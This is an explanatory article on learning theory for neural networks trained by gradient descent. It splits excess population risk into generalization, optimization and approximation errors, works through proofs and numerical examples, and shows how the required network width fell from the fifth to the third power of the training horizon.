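# Excess population risk of gradient descent on neural networks: generalization, optimization and approximation error

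## What is the excess population risk of a trained network?

The excess population risk of a trained model is the amount by which its average error on new data exceeds that of a reference predictor. Statisticians judge learning methods by this difference rather than by the error itself because some problems are so noisy that even an ideal predictor makes large errors. The difference is hard to bound for a neural network trained by gradient descent. The network often has many more weights than training examples, so very different weights can fit the same examples. The training loss is also nonconvex, so gradient descent may not reach its global minimum. Proofs that deal with both difficulties appeared from the late 2010s on, mostly for networks with a single hidden layer. Many of them split the excess risk into generalization, optimization and approximation errors and bound each one.

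### The data and the two risks

Each data point is a pair (x, y) drawn from a probability distribution P, where the input x is a list of d numbers and the label y is a single number. For house prices, x could hold the floor area, age and distance to the nearest station, and y the sale price. P is unknown, and the learner has only a sample S of n independent draws from it. The theory assumes that new data also come from P.

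If a predictor f outputs f(x) and the true label is y, the squared loss is ½(f(x) − y)². The ½ is there to cancel the 2 that appears when one differentiates the square. Averaging this loss over the whole distribution gives the population risk, and averaging it over the sample gives the empirical risk, also called the training loss:

L(f) = ½ E[(f(x) − y)²]

L_S(f) = (1/2n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)²

Of the population risk L(f) and the training loss L_S(f), only the training loss can be computed. For a predictor chosen before seeing the sample, the two are equal on average. But training picks weights that make L_S small on one particular sample, so the training loss of a trained network tends to be lower than its population risk.

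### The network and its training

Most of the results below concern a two-layer network, which Wang, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, write as

f_W(x) = m^(−c) Σ_k a_k σ(w_k · x), with k running from 1 to m.

The network has m hidden units, where m is the width. Each unit takes the dot product of the input with its own weight vector w_k and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation. The network adds the results with signs a_k, each +1 or −1, and multiplies the sum by 1/m^c, where the scaling exponent c lies between ½ and 1. At c = 1 (mean-field scaling), the output is a signed average of the units. At c = ½ (kernel scaling), the factor 1/m^c is larger, and the output stays moderate at the start of training only because the random signs make most of the sum cancel.

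The signs a_k stay fixed, and training changes only W, the table of all m·d weights. This is a simplification, since practitioners train every layer, but the output still depends nonlinearly on W. For their proofs, Wang and colleagues need an activation σ that is bounded and twice differentiable. The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) qualify, but the popular ReLU, max(z, 0), does not because it has a kink at zero.

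A network is over-parameterised when it has far more weights than training examples. With 20 inputs and 5,000 hidden units, the network above has 100,000 weights, or 100 per example when trained on 1,000 examples.

Gradient descent starts from some weights W_0 and repeats one update T times:

W_{t+1} = W_t − η ∇L_S(W_t)

The gradient ∇L_S points in the direction in which the training loss rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the weights downhill. The step size η sets how far they move. For a single hidden unit the update works out as

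w_k ← w_k − η · (1/n) Σ_i (f_W(x_i) − y_i) · m^(−c) a_k σ′(w_k · x_i) x_i

If the network's output at x_i is too high, f_W(x_i) − y_i is positive. With an increasing activation, a unit with sign +1 then shifts its weights away from x_i, which lowers its contribution there, and a unit with sign −1 shifts its weights towards x_i and subtracts more. Gradient descent uses all n examples at every step, while stochastic gradient descent uses one randomly chosen example and so needs less computation per step. The product ηT, called the training horizon, measures how long training has run, so 1,000 steps of size 0.1 and 10,000 steps of size 0.01 both give a horizon of 100.

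The formula also shows why the starting weights are usually random. The update for unit k depends on k only through a_k and w_k, so two units with the same sign and starting weights stay identical. A network whose units all started with the same weights would therefore be only as expressive as one with two units, whatever its width. Random initialization prevents this. As is common in this literature, Nguyen and Mücke (2023), in *How many Neurons do we need?*, draw half of the units at random and give each one a twin with the same weights and the opposite sign. The twins cancel, so the untrained network outputs exactly zero for every input, which shortens the proofs. Randomness is not always necessary, since the risk bounds in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks* (Richards and Kuzborskij, 2021) hold for any W_0.

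### Two benchmarks

Papers measure excess population risk relative to one of two baselines. The first is the best network W*, the weights that minimise the population risk among all networks of the given shape and width (the weights with the smallest norm, if several sets tie). The second is the regression function f*(x) = E[y | x], the average label among all cases with input x. No predictor has a lower squared-loss risk than f*.

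The reason takes a few lines, which Kakade sets out in the lecture notes *Introduction and the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*. Write the error f(x) − y as the sum of f(x) − f*(x) and f*(x) − y, and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because at every x the labels scatter evenly around f*(x). With the ½ put back, what remains is

L(f) = ½ E[(f(x) − f*(x))²] + ½ E[Var(y | x)]

The second term does not depend on f. It is the label noise, the variation in labels among cases with identical inputs, and no amount of data, width or training can bring the risk below it. For example, two houses with the same recorded features can sell at different prices. Richards and Kuzborskij write this minimum risk as σ², leaving out the ½ in their own loss; in the convention used here it is σ²/2. The excess risk over the regression function is therefore the first term, half the mean squared distance between f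 and f*.

A small example shows how much the two benchmarks can differ. Let x be a single number, uniform on [−1, 1], and let the label be 0.5 + 0.2 or 0.5 − 0.2 with equal probability. Then f* is the constant 0.5 and the noise floor is ½ · 0.2² = 0.02. In the two-layer ReLU network, every unit outputs zero at x = 0 and is linear on either side, so at any width the network can only represent two straight lines that meet at the origin. It cannot represent the constant 0.5, and its closest approximation is 0.75·|x|. For this case, *Lottery Tickets with Nonzero Biases* (2021) gives 1/8 as the smallest possible squared error, integrated over the interval. Averaging over the interval and halving for the loss gives 1/32, about 0.031. Suppose gradient descent on some finite sample ends at a population risk of 0.061.

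| Predictor | Population risk | Excess over W* | Excess over f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression function f* | 0.020 | −0.031 | 0 |
| Best network W* | 0.051 | 0 | 0.031 |
| Trained network | 0.061 | 0.010 | 0.041 |

The last two columns differ by 0.031 in every row, which is the error due to what the network cannot express. More examples could shrink the 0.010, but neither more examples nor more hidden units would reduce the 0.031. A tanh network does even worse on this problem. Its output at −x is always minus its output at x, so its best approximation to a constant is zero everywhere, which has a risk of 0.145.

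A network can fit its training data perfectly even when no network of its kind can match the regression function. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) studied the same ReLU network with inputs on a circle and proved that, at any width, its output contains no waves of odd frequency three or higher. If the labels are exactly cos(3θ) and the inputs are spread evenly over the circle, the regression function has zero risk, but the best network outputs zero everywhere and has risk ¼. When they fitted a network with 2,000 hidden units to 51 points from this curve, it matched every point but was badly wrong between them.

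Both cases have a simple fix. Basri and colleagues append a constant coordinate to every input, which lets each unit shift its kink away from the origin, so the network can represent the missing frequencies. In the coin-flip example, the network can then output exactly 0.5, so W* reaches the noise floor and the two benchmarks are equal. Richards and Kuzborskij call this the well-specified case.

W* may not exist. *Best k-layer neural network approximations* (2019) proves that for two-layer networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid units, the empirical risk in general has no minimizer, because it approaches its infimum only as the weights grow without limit. The population risk may have no minimizer for the same reason. Analyses that use W* assume that it exists, and a bound that grows with the size of W* is vacuous when no finite W* exists.

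### Who uses which benchmark

Stability analyses, which are based on how far the trained weights move when one training example changes, measure the excess against W*. Examples include Lei, Jin and Ying's *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks* (2022), work by Wang and colleagues, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026). Kernel analyses rely on the fact that a very wide network trains almost like a linear method built on a fixed similarity function, the neural tangent kernel, and they measure the excess against the regression function. Nguyen and Mücke bound the distance to this function, as do Zhou, Wang and colleagues in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

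The kernel benchmark is more demanding, and results that use it need assumptions about how smooth f* is with respect to the kernel. A stability bound needs no such assumption about f*, but it doesn't show how good W* is. In the tanh example above, a network that always outputs zero would have zero excess risk over W*. The survey by Zhou and colleagues mentions both the O(1/√n) rate from the stability literature and the kernel rates, but the two kinds of rate bound the same quantity only in the well-specified case. Richards and Kuzborskij use stability but assume the well-specified case, so they can show that the risk falls to the noise floor.

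In the stability papers, "low noise" means L(W*) = 0. Since L(W*) is the sum of the noise floor and the network's approximation error, both must be zero. Clean labels are not enough if the network cannot express the target, as in the cos(3θ) example.

### How to read a rate

Wang and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the width, the training horizon and the size of W*, the expected excess risk over W* is O(1/√n). This means that the excess is at most C/√n for large enough n, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on n. Papers rarely work out C, so the result gives no numerical bound for any particular n, but it does show how the guarantee improves with more data. For example, if the bound is 0.05 for 1,000 examples, it is 0.005 for 100,000.

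| Rate | Bound shrinks by, when n grows 100-fold | Examples needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| n^(−1/4) | 3.2 | 16 times as many |
| n^(−1/2), i.e. 1/√n | 10 | 4 times as many |
| n^(−2/3) | 22 | 2.8 times as many |
| n^(−1), i.e. 1/n | 100 | twice as many |

A ≲ B means that A is at most a constant times B, A ≳ B means that B ≲ A, and A ≍ B means that both hold. Conventions vary slightly, and Richards and Kuzborskij also use ≲ to hide logarithmic factors in n.

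Published rates do not all bound the same quantity. Nguyen and Mücke bound the distance between the network and f*, and the excess risk is the square of that distance, so a rate of n^(−1/4) in their result is a rate of n^(−1/2) for the excess risk. Their bound also holds with a chosen probability over the draw of the sample, whereas Lei and colleagues and Wang and colleagues bound the average over samples, under which a network trained on an unlucky sample can still do much worse. The bound of Nguyen and Mücke includes a factor log³(6/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure, so raising the confidence from 90 to 99 per cent makes the bound almost four times larger.

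Finally, a rate like O(1/√n) describes a sequence of training runs in which the width and the training horizon change with the sample size n. When the best network stays within a bounded distance of the starting weights, Lei and colleagues obtain 1/√n with a width that grows like n^(3/2). If the sample grows a hundredfold, their bound shrinks tenfold and the width grows a thousandfold.

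## How does the excess risk split into three errors?

The excess risk E[L(W_T)] − L(W*) is a difference between two population risks, but gradient descent only minimizes the training loss. Proofs therefore add and subtract training losses to split the excess risk into differences that can each be bounded.

The shortest version has two terms. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* uses it for convex losses:

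E[L(W_T)] − L(W*) = E[L(W_T) − L_S(W_T)] + E[L_S(W_T) − L_S(W*)]

The generalization error is the difference between the population risk and the training loss at the trained weights. The rest of the excess risk is the difference between the training loss that gradient descent reached and the loss of W* on the same examples.

This works well if W* lies close to the starting weights W_0, but W* may be farther away than gradient descent can travel in T steps. Suppose, for example, that W* has risk 0.050 and lies at distance 100 from W_0, while another network at distance 10 has risk 0.060. A run too short to travel 100 may still do as well as the nearby network, so that network is the more useful comparison. Wang and colleagues and Lei and colleagues therefore compare the trained network with one that balances low risk against a short distance from W_0.

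### Deriving the identity

For a penalty strength λ > 0, the comparator W_λ is the network that minimises

L(W) + (λ/2)‖W − W_0‖²

where ‖W − W_0‖² is the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. Write P_λ for the minimum value, that is, L(W_λ) + (λ/2)‖W_λ − W_0‖². The derivation takes three steps.

1. Add and subtract the expected training loss of the trained network:
E[L(W_T)] − L(W*) = E[L(W_T) − L_S(W_T)] + E[L_S(W_T)] − L(W*)

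2. Add and subtract P_λ in the last part:
E[L_S(W_T)] − L(W*) = (E[L_S(W_T)] − P_λ) + (P_λ − L(W*))

3. In the first bracket, replace L(W_λ), which is part of P_λ, by E[L_S(W_λ)].

The excess risk is then the sum of

- the generalization error, E[L(W_T) − L_S(W_T)];
- the optimization error, E[L_S(W_T) − L_S(W_λ) − (λ/2)‖W_λ − W_0‖²];
- the approximation error, L(W_λ) + (λ/2)‖W_λ − W_0‖² − L(W*).

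Steps 1 and 2 would work with any number in place of P_λ. Step 3 is valid because the comparator W_λ depends only on the data distribution and the starting weights, not on the sample, so its training loss equals its population risk on average. If W_0 is random, the same argument applies to each value of W_0, because W_0 is independent of the sample. The argument fails for W_T, which depends on the sample, and the generalization error is the average gap between the population risk and training loss of W_T.

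The identity is exact and holds for any training method, loss and λ, without assuming convexity or a minimum network width. The hard part is bounding the three terms.

The penalty grows with the distance from W_0, so the penalised risk has a minimiser even when W* does not exist, as long as L is continuous. In that case, the identity holds with L(W*) replaced by the infimum of the population risk.

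### Which terms can be negative

The approximation error cannot be negative, since L(W_λ) is at least L(W*) and the penalty is at least zero. The generalization error can be positive or negative on a single training sample. Before training, its average over samples is zero, and it is negative when unusually noisy labels raise the training loss above the population risk.

The optimization error is often negative, even on average, because its definition subtracts the penalty and because gradient descent can fit the noise in the labels, which a network chosen without seeing the sample cannot do. If the trained network matches every example exactly, L_S(W_T) is zero while L_S(W_λ) stays near the noise floor or above it. The optimization error therefore does not measure the gap between the final training loss and the lowest possible one.

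### Why the penalty is 1/(ηT)

The identity holds for every λ, but the standard choice is λ = 1/(ηT). The reason is clearest for convex losses. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, prove that after T sufficiently small steps on a smooth convex function f, starting from θ_0, the weights θ_T satisfy

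f(θ_T) ≤ f(z) + (‖θ_0 − z‖² − ‖θ_T − z‖²)/(2ηT)

for every point z. Take f to be the training loss and z the comparator, and drop the negative term. The inequality then says that the optimization error is at most zero whenever λ is at least 1/(ηT). A larger λ would only raise the approximation error, so 1/(ηT) is the smallest penalty for which this argument works. The training loss of a neural network is not convex, and the bound for networks has an additional positive term that shrinks with width.

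With this choice, training time plays the part that the size of the model class plays in older theory. At W_0 the penalty is zero, so P_λ is at most L(W_0). The penalty at the comparator is therefore at most L(W_0) too, which gives

‖W_λ − W_0‖ ≤ √(2ηT · L(W_0)).

If the untrained network has risk 0.5, the comparator lies within distance 10 of the starting point W_0 at a horizon of 100 and within distance 100 at a horizon of 10,000. The squared distance that gradient descent travels is also O(ηT), so longer training lets both the trained network and the comparator lie farther from W_0.

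In the invented example above, a horizon of 10,000 gives λ = 0.0001. The penalty is 0.5 for W* but only 0.005 for the nearby network, so the approximation error is at most 0.060 + 0.005 − 0.050 = 0.015. A proof that used W* as the comparison point would have to include the full 0.5 penalty.

For convex problems, stopping early also loosely resembles adding an explicit penalty to the training loss. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, compare the weights along the gradient descent path with the minimisers of the penalised training loss. For convex and smooth problems, the ratio of the two weight vectors' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees.

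Papers define the penalised objective differently. Lei and colleagues leave out the factor ½ in the penalty, which at most doubles the approximation error. Richards and Kuzborskij penalise the training loss instead of the population risk and compare the trained network with the minimum of that penalised loss. With equal penalties, this minimum is on average no larger than P_λ, because on each sample it is at most the penalised training loss of W_λ. But it changes with the sample, while the approximation error in the population version depends only on the data distribution, the network, the starting weights and λ.

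### How the terms move during training

All three errors can be computed exactly for a model with a single weight w that predicts w for every input. In this invented example, the labels do not depend on the input and have mean 1 and variance 4, the sample has 10 examples, and gradient descent starts at w = 0 with step size η = 0.1. The best weight is 1, and its risk of 2 comes entirely from label noise. After T steps, the weight is (1 − 0.9^T) times the average label in the sample. The generalization error is 0.4 · (1 − 0.9^T), and the approximation error is 1/(2(1 + ηT)).

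| Steps T | Horizon ηT | Generalization error | Optimization error | Approximation error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.164 | −0.289 | 0.333 | 0.208 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.261 | −0.365 | 0.250 | 0.146 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.351 | −0.356 | 0.167 | 0.162 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.398 | −0.283 | 0.083 | 0.198 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.400 | −0.224 | 0.024 | 0.200 |

The generalization error rises because the weight moves towards the average of these particular ten labels. The approximation error must fall in any model because a lighter penalty lowers the penalised risk of every network, and therefore the minimum.

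The optimization error first falls and then rises because it is measured against P_λ, which changes as the penalty weakens. Adding the approximation error cancels P_λ and leaves the expected training loss minus L(W*). This sum is 0.044 at 5 steps, −0.115 at 10 and −0.200 at 200, and it cannot rise while each step lowers the training loss. The excess risk is lowest after about 12 steps and then climbs to 0.200, so stopping at about 12 steps avoids more than a quarter of the final excess.

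Proofs bound each error from above separately, which loses the cancellation between them. After 10 steps, the best general upper bound on the optimization error for a convex loss is zero. Adding the other two errors gives a bound of 0.511 on the excess risk, three and a half times its true value of 0.146.

### The older split over a fixed class

*The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) fixes a family F of functions and compares the population risk of four predictors: the best predictor of any kind, the best function in F, the function in F with the lowest training loss, and the function that the optimizer returns. The returned function's excess risk over the best predictor of any kind is the sum of the three gaps between neighbours in this list. Two of these gaps have the same names as terms in the split for gradient descent but measure different things.

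| | Bottou and Bousquet | Gradient descent split |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | Best function in F against the best predictor of any kind | Comparator, with its penalty, against the best network |
| Error from finite data | Estimation error: lowest-training-loss function in F against the best function in F | Generalization error: population risk against training loss of the trained network |
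| Optimization error | Returned function against the lowest-training-loss function, by population risk | Trained network against the comparator, by training loss, less the penalty |

A larger family lowers the approximation error and raises the estimation error. More examples lower the estimation error but take longer to process. Bottou and Bousquet also let the optimizer stop within a tolerance ρ of the lowest training loss. They argue that the training loss only approximates the population risk, so minimising it precisely wastes time. When computing time is the limit, a looser tolerance leaves time to process more examples. In their analysis of models that are linear in the weights, stochastic gradient descent generalizes best for a given computing time, although it is among the worst at minimising the training loss.

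In that framework, stopping early helps by saving time, but in the one-weight example it would help even with unlimited time. The estimation error in that example is 0.200, the excess risk of the sample average. After 10 steps the excess risk is 0.146, so Bottou and Bousquet's optimization error is 0.146 − 0.200 = −0.054. The negative value means that the imperfectly optimized weight predicts better than the exact minimiser.

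The estimation error is hard to bound usefully when the fixed family is large. For models linear in d weights, the standard bound with n examples is a constant times √(d/n). With 100,000 weights and 1,000 examples, √(d/n) is 10, which makes the bound uninformative for a loss below 1. The split for gradient descent avoids this problem because its generalization error involves only the weights that training reaches. Bottou and Bousquet note that a penalty can replace a limit on the size of the family, and the horizon provides such a penalty.

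Giving up the fixed class has drawbacks. Bottou and Bousquet's estimation error does not depend on the optimizer, so it measures shortfall that would remain with unlimited computing. In the gradient descent split, all three terms change with the horizon, and no term isolates the effect of too little data or too little computing. The results also apply only to the algorithm in the proof. For momentum, which adds a running sum of past gradients to each step, Lei and his co-authors had to derive new bounds. Finally, the split leaves out the error due to what the architecture cannot express. In the coin-flip example with the ReLU network, the gap of 0.031 between W* and the regression function is Bottou and Bousquet's approximation error, which the split against W* omits.

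### Other splits for neural networks

Richards and Rabbat (2021) had already split the excess risk into generalization, optimization and approximation errors in *Learning with Gradient Descent and Weakly Convex Losses*. They assume that the loss is weakly convex, meaning its curvature is never below −ε. Adding the penalty ε‖W − W_0‖² makes such a loss convex, so standard optimization results apply to the penalized loss. Gradient descent still runs on the original training loss. The penalty appears only in the proof, and the approximation error comes from adding it.

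The bound on this approximation error is proportional to ε and grows with the horizon, whereas the comparator's approximation error, defined above, falls. Width keeps the bound small, since ε is of order m^(−c) for a two-layer network in which only the hidden layer is trained. The theorem applies to a randomly chosen step of the run, not the last one. It assumes a loss with bounded slope, such as the logistic loss, so it does not directly cover the squared loss.

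Kernel analyses instead split the distance between the trained network and the regression function. Zhou and colleagues describe steps from the trained network to its linear approximation at initialisation, then to gradient descent with the network's tangent kernel, then to the same method with access to the whole distribution, and finally to the regression function. In some proofs, the whole-distribution step is the minimiser of a penalised population risk, so it plays the same role as W_λ. This sequence fails for deep ReLU networks because the gradient for one layer also depends on the weights of the others, so Zhou and colleagues add a step, gradient descent with the kernel of an infinitely wide network.

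### Bias and variance

The bias-variance decomposition splits the excess risk differently. It uses the average prediction at each input over models trained on many samples of size n. Under squared loss, the bias is the squared distance from this average to the regression function, and the variance is the spread of individual predictions around the average. In the one-weight example after 10 steps, with the factor ½, the bias is 0.061 and the variance is 0.085. They add up to the same excess of 0.146, but neither equals any of the three errors in the table.

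Textbooks and papers often treat bias as another name for Bottou and Bousquet's approximation error and variance as another name for their estimation error. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, derive the exact relation. They divide the estimation error into the risk of the average prediction minus that of the best function in the class, which they call the estimation bias, and a remainder, the estimation variance. Then

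bias = approximation error + estimation bias

variance = optimization error + estimation variance.

For ordinary least squares the estimation bias and the optimization error are both zero, so the two decompositions agree.

In general the estimation bias can be negative, because the average of several functions in a class may lie outside the class. Brown and Ali give the example of regression stumps, which predict one value below a threshold and another above it. The average of two stumps with different thresholds takes three values and can fit better than any single stump. In their experiment with regression trees, the bias fell to zero beyond depth 6 even though the best tree of that depth still had a positive approximation error. The same can happen with neural networks, since the average of two networks with m hidden units generally needs 2m units. A bias of zero therefore does not show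 that a network is large enough to represent the regression function.

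## How far does gradient descent lower the training loss?

For a convex training loss, Paik and colleagues' inequality implies that the optimization error is at most zero when λ = 1/(ηT). The proof is a few lines long and uses convexity in only one step, which has to change for a neural network.

### The proof for a convex loss

A loss is smooth with constant ρ if its curvature is at most ρ in every direction. With a step size of at most 1/ρ, gradient descent cannot overshoot badly, and every step lowers the loss by an amount that depends on the gradient:

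L_S(W_{t+1}) ≤ L_S(W_t) − (η/2)‖∇L_S(W_t)‖²

A convex loss also lies above each of its tangents. For any weights W, this means

L_S(W_t) ≤ L_S(W) − ∇L_S(W_t) · (W − W_t)

Insert the second inequality into the first. Since W_{t+1} = W_t − η∇L_S(W_t), expanding the square ‖W − W_{t+1}‖² turns the gradient terms into a difference of squared distances:

L_S(W_{t+1}) ≤ L_S(W) + (‖W − W_t‖² − ‖W − W_{t+1}‖²)/(2η)

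Now add up these inequalities for all T steps. Each squared distance appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the distances at the start and the end survive. The final loss is at most the average of the losses along the way, because no step raises the loss. Dividing by T gives

L_S(W_T) ≤ L_S(W) + (‖W − W_0‖² − ‖W − W_T‖²)/(2ηT)

Without the negative term, this is the bound L_S(W_T) ≤ L_S(W) + ‖W − W_0‖²/(2ηT).

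Being able to choose W helps even in the one-weight example. After 10 steps of size 0.1, the training loss exceeds its minimum by 0.061ȳ², where ȳ is the average label in the sample. The bound on this gap is 0.5ȳ² with W = ȳ, but 0.25ȳ² with W = ȳ/2, which is closer to the starting point.

### Why a wide network is nearly convex

For a neural network the tangent inequality can fail, and the size of the failure depends on how negative the curvature gets. Suppose the curvature of L_S is never below −ε on the straight line from W_t to W. Taylor's theorem then gives the tangent inequality with one extra term:

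L_S(W_t) ≤ L_S(W) − ∇L_S(W_t) · (W − W_t) + (ε/2)‖W − W_t‖²

The proof uses weak convexity in this step. The rest of the argument is unchanged, and the final bound gains the average of (ε/2)‖W − W_t‖² over the run. The remaining task is to find ε and the distances ‖W − W_t‖.

The curvature comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a single example, the loss is ½(f_W(x) − y)² and its gradient is (f_W(x) − y)∇f_W(x). Differentiating again gives

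∇²ℓ = ∇f ∇fᵀ + (f − y)∇²f

In any direction v, the product ∇f ∇fᵀ has curvature (∇f · v)², which is never negative. Any negative curvature therefore comes from the residual f − y multiplied by the network's second derivative.

That second derivative is small in a wide network. Each hidden unit depends only on its own weights, so the matrix ∇²f consists of m separate blocks, one per unit, with zeros elsewhere. The block for unit k is m^(−c) a_k σ″(w_k · x) xxᵀ. Let B″ be the largest value of |σ″| and C_x the largest input length, and take a direction v of length 1 whose part for unit k is v_k. The curvature of f in this direction is at most

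m^(−c) B″ Σ_k (v_k · x)² ≤ m^(−c) B″ C_x² Σ_k ‖v_k‖² = m^(−c) B″ C_x²

Adding units does not increase the curvature, because a step of fixed length is split among the units. This leaves only the factor m^(−c), so the most negative curvature is of order m^(−c) times the residual.

The size of the nonnegative part is the squared length of ∇f. This is a sum of m terms, each at most m^(−2c) B′² C_x², where B′ bounds |σ′|, so it is of order m^(1−2c). At kernel scaling (c = ½) it does not shrink with width, while the negative part shrinks like 1/√m. For tanh units (B′ = 1 and B″ ≈ 0.77), inputs of length at most 1 and a residual of 1, the curvature can be as low as −0.077 with 100 hidden units and −0.0077 with 10,000, while the positive part may still be as large as 1 at either width.

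At mean-field scaling (c = 1), both parts shrink like 1/m. The loss becomes flatter as the network widens, but the negative curvature does not shrink relative to the positive.

The same calculation gives the smoothness constant. A sum of m bounded units times m^(−c) is at most of order m^(1−c), and so is the residual. Multiplying by the m^(−c) of the second derivative gives m^(1−2c), the order of the gradient part. Wang and colleagues obtain

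ρ = C_x² ( (B′² + B·B″)/m^(2c−1) + B″C_y/m^c )

where B bounds |σ| and C_y bounds the labels. In the tanh example with 10,000 units, kernel scaling and labels between −1 and 1, ρ is about 1.78. The proofs for networks use η ≤ 1/(2ρ), which allows steps of up to 0.28 here, whatever the number of examples.

This crude limit on the residual is good enough for ρ but useless for ε. At kernel scaling it allows residuals of order √m, which would cancel the 1/√m and leave negative curvature of order 1. Richards and Kuzborskij use two facts to do better. At the weights W_t the average residual is at most √(2L_S(W_t)), and this never exceeds its starting value because the training loss never rises. Moving a distance r away from W_t changes each output by at most C_x B′ m^(½−c) r, by the limit on ∇f. At kernel scaling, the negative curvature between W_t and W is therefore at most of order

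(1 + ‖W − W_t‖)/√m

So ε itself depends on how far apart the weights are.

### How far the weights can travel

The descent inequality also limits the distance travelled, with no need for convexity. Summed over T steps, it gives

(η/2) Σ_t ‖∇L_S(W_t)‖² ≤ L_S(W_0) − L_S(W_T) ≤ L_S(W_0)

The total movement W_T − W_0 is −η times the sum of the gradients. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared length of a sum of T vectors is at most T times the sum of their squared lengths. Hence

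‖W_T − W_0‖² ≤ η²T Σ_t ‖∇L_S(W_t)‖² ≤ 2ηT · L_S(W_0)

If C_0 bounds the initial loss on every example, the weights stay within a distance √(2C_0ηT) of their initial values. For C_0 = 0.5 and ηT = 100, this bound is 10. A movement of 10 spread over 10,000 hidden units typically changes each unit's weight vector by 0.1.

The bound is nearly tight for a loss that decreases with constant slope and reaches zero exactly at the last step, where the true distance is smaller only by a factor of √2. In most runs the loss does not fall this way. In the one-weight example, the weight approaches ȳ and stops, while the bound keeps growing throughout training. The next improvement in the theory came from this gap between the bound and the true distance.

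### Where the fifth power comes from

Putting the pieces together at kernel scaling, Richards and Kuzborskij prove that, for suitable constants b and b′,

L_S(W_T) ≤ min_W { L_S(W) + ‖W − W_0‖²/(ηT) + b‖W − W_0‖³/√m } + b′(ηT)^(3/2)/√m

The constants depend on the activation, the inputs and the initial loss, but not on n, m or T. The telescoping sum gives a denominator of 2ηT for the squared distance, and this formula uses ηT, so the bound is valid but that term is twice as large as the proof requires. The bound holds for every training sample.

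The minimum runs over all networks of the given shape. Suppose one of them, at distance 5 from the start, fits every example exactly. For a very wide network, the bound on the training loss is then about 25/100 = 0.25 at a horizon of 100 and 0.025 at a horizon of 1,000. The proof shows that the training loss gets at least as low as the bound, but not that gradient descent finds this network.

The terms with √m are the price of nonconvexity. The negative curvature is of order ‖W − W_t‖/√m and multiplies ‖W − W_t‖², which makes a cube. By the triangle inequality, ‖W − W_t‖ is at most ‖W − W_0‖ plus the distance travelled, and the cube of √(ηT) is (ηT)^(3/2). For the price to be no larger than the main term, which is of order 1/(ηT), the width has to satisfy

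(ηT)^(3/2)/√m ≲ 1/(ηT), so √m ≳ (ηT)^(5/2), so m ≳ (ηT)^5

With constants set to 1, a horizon of 10 calls for 100,000 hidden units and a horizon of 100 for ten billion.

These widths are sufficient for the proof, but the loss probably behaves as if nearly convex at much smaller widths. Richards and Kuzborskij trained a sigmoid network on inputs from a sphere in ten dimensions, with labels produced by a single sigmoid unit. They found that the gradient was almost monotone. A gradient is monotone if its change between any two points has a nonnegative inner product with the displacement between them, as is true for any convex loss. The run had 10,000 steps of size 1, which is a horizon of 10^4, so a width equal to the fifth power of the horizon would be 10^20 units, far beyond any experiment.

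### How the fifth power became a third

The fifth power rests on the assumption that the weights W_t may be √(ηT) away from the comparator. Lei and colleagues show that they are usually much closer, by using a term that the convex proof throws away. The telescoping sum contains −‖W − W_T‖²/(2ηT). Keep it, set W to the comparator W_λ, and solve for the distance at step t. Leaving out constants, the average over samples satisfies

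E‖W_λ − W_t‖² ≲ ‖W_λ − W_0‖² + ηt · (L(W_λ) − average E[L_S(W_s)]) + curvature term

where the average runs over the steps s before t.

If the network's training loss stayed above the comparator's, the middle term would be negative, and the weights could not move far. But a network can fit noise and push its training loss below L(W_λ). Lei and colleagues therefore replace the training losses with population risks, which adds the generalization error. They use a stability argument to bound this error by order ηT/n times the average training loss. Under a condition discussed in the next subsection, the population risk never falls below L(W_λ) along the path, so the middle term drops out and only the generalization error is left.

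The curvature term is at most of order ηT · √(ηT/m) times the largest squared distance along the path. Once m exceeds a constant times (ηT)³, this is less than half of that largest squared distance, so one can move it to the left-hand side. The result is

E‖W_λ − W_t‖² ≲ ((ηT)²/n) · (average training loss) + ‖W_λ − W_0‖²

If the horizon is at most of order √n and the comparator is within a fixed distance of the start, the right-hand side is a constant. For 10,000 examples, this covers horizons up to about 100. Gradient descent may still move √(ηT) from the start in the worst case, but on average it stays near the comparator.

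In the bound on the training loss, the price of nonconvexity is now of order √(ηT)/√m instead of (ηT)^(3/2)/√m. Requiring it to be at most 1/(ηT) gives m ≳ (ηT)³. At a horizon of 100 that is a million units instead of ten billion. Counting the powers of the horizon that √m has to match shows where the saving occurs:

| Source of the power | Richards and Kuzborskij | Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
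| Distance inside the curvature | ½ | ½ |
| Squared distance to the comparator | 1 | 0 |
| Required accuracy of 1/(ηT) | 1 | 1 |
| Total for √m | 5/2 | 3/2 |
| Power for m | 5 | 3 |

The remaining ½ in the first row looks avoidable, since the curvature also depends on the distance to the comparator, which is now bounded. Without the ½, the power would be 2. But the new bound controls the average squared distance, while the proof needs the average cubed distance, which a few unlucky samples can make large. Lei and colleagues therefore use the worst-case bound √(ηT) for one of the three factors of the distance. They leave open whether a smaller width would be enough.

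### A side condition and its removal

Dropping the middle term requires the network's expected population risk to be at least L(W_λ) at every step before T, so gradient descent must never do better on average than the comparator on new data. This is an odd requirement, and nobody can check it in practice because the population risk is unknown.

The condition can fail in very simple cases. In the one-weight example without label noise, every label is 1. At a horizon of 1, the comparator minimises ½(w − 1)² + ½w², which gives w = 0.5 and a risk of 0.125. After 9 of the 10 steps, gradient descent has reached w = 0.613, with a risk of 0.075. The condition fails because gradient descent has already reached a lower risk than the comparator.

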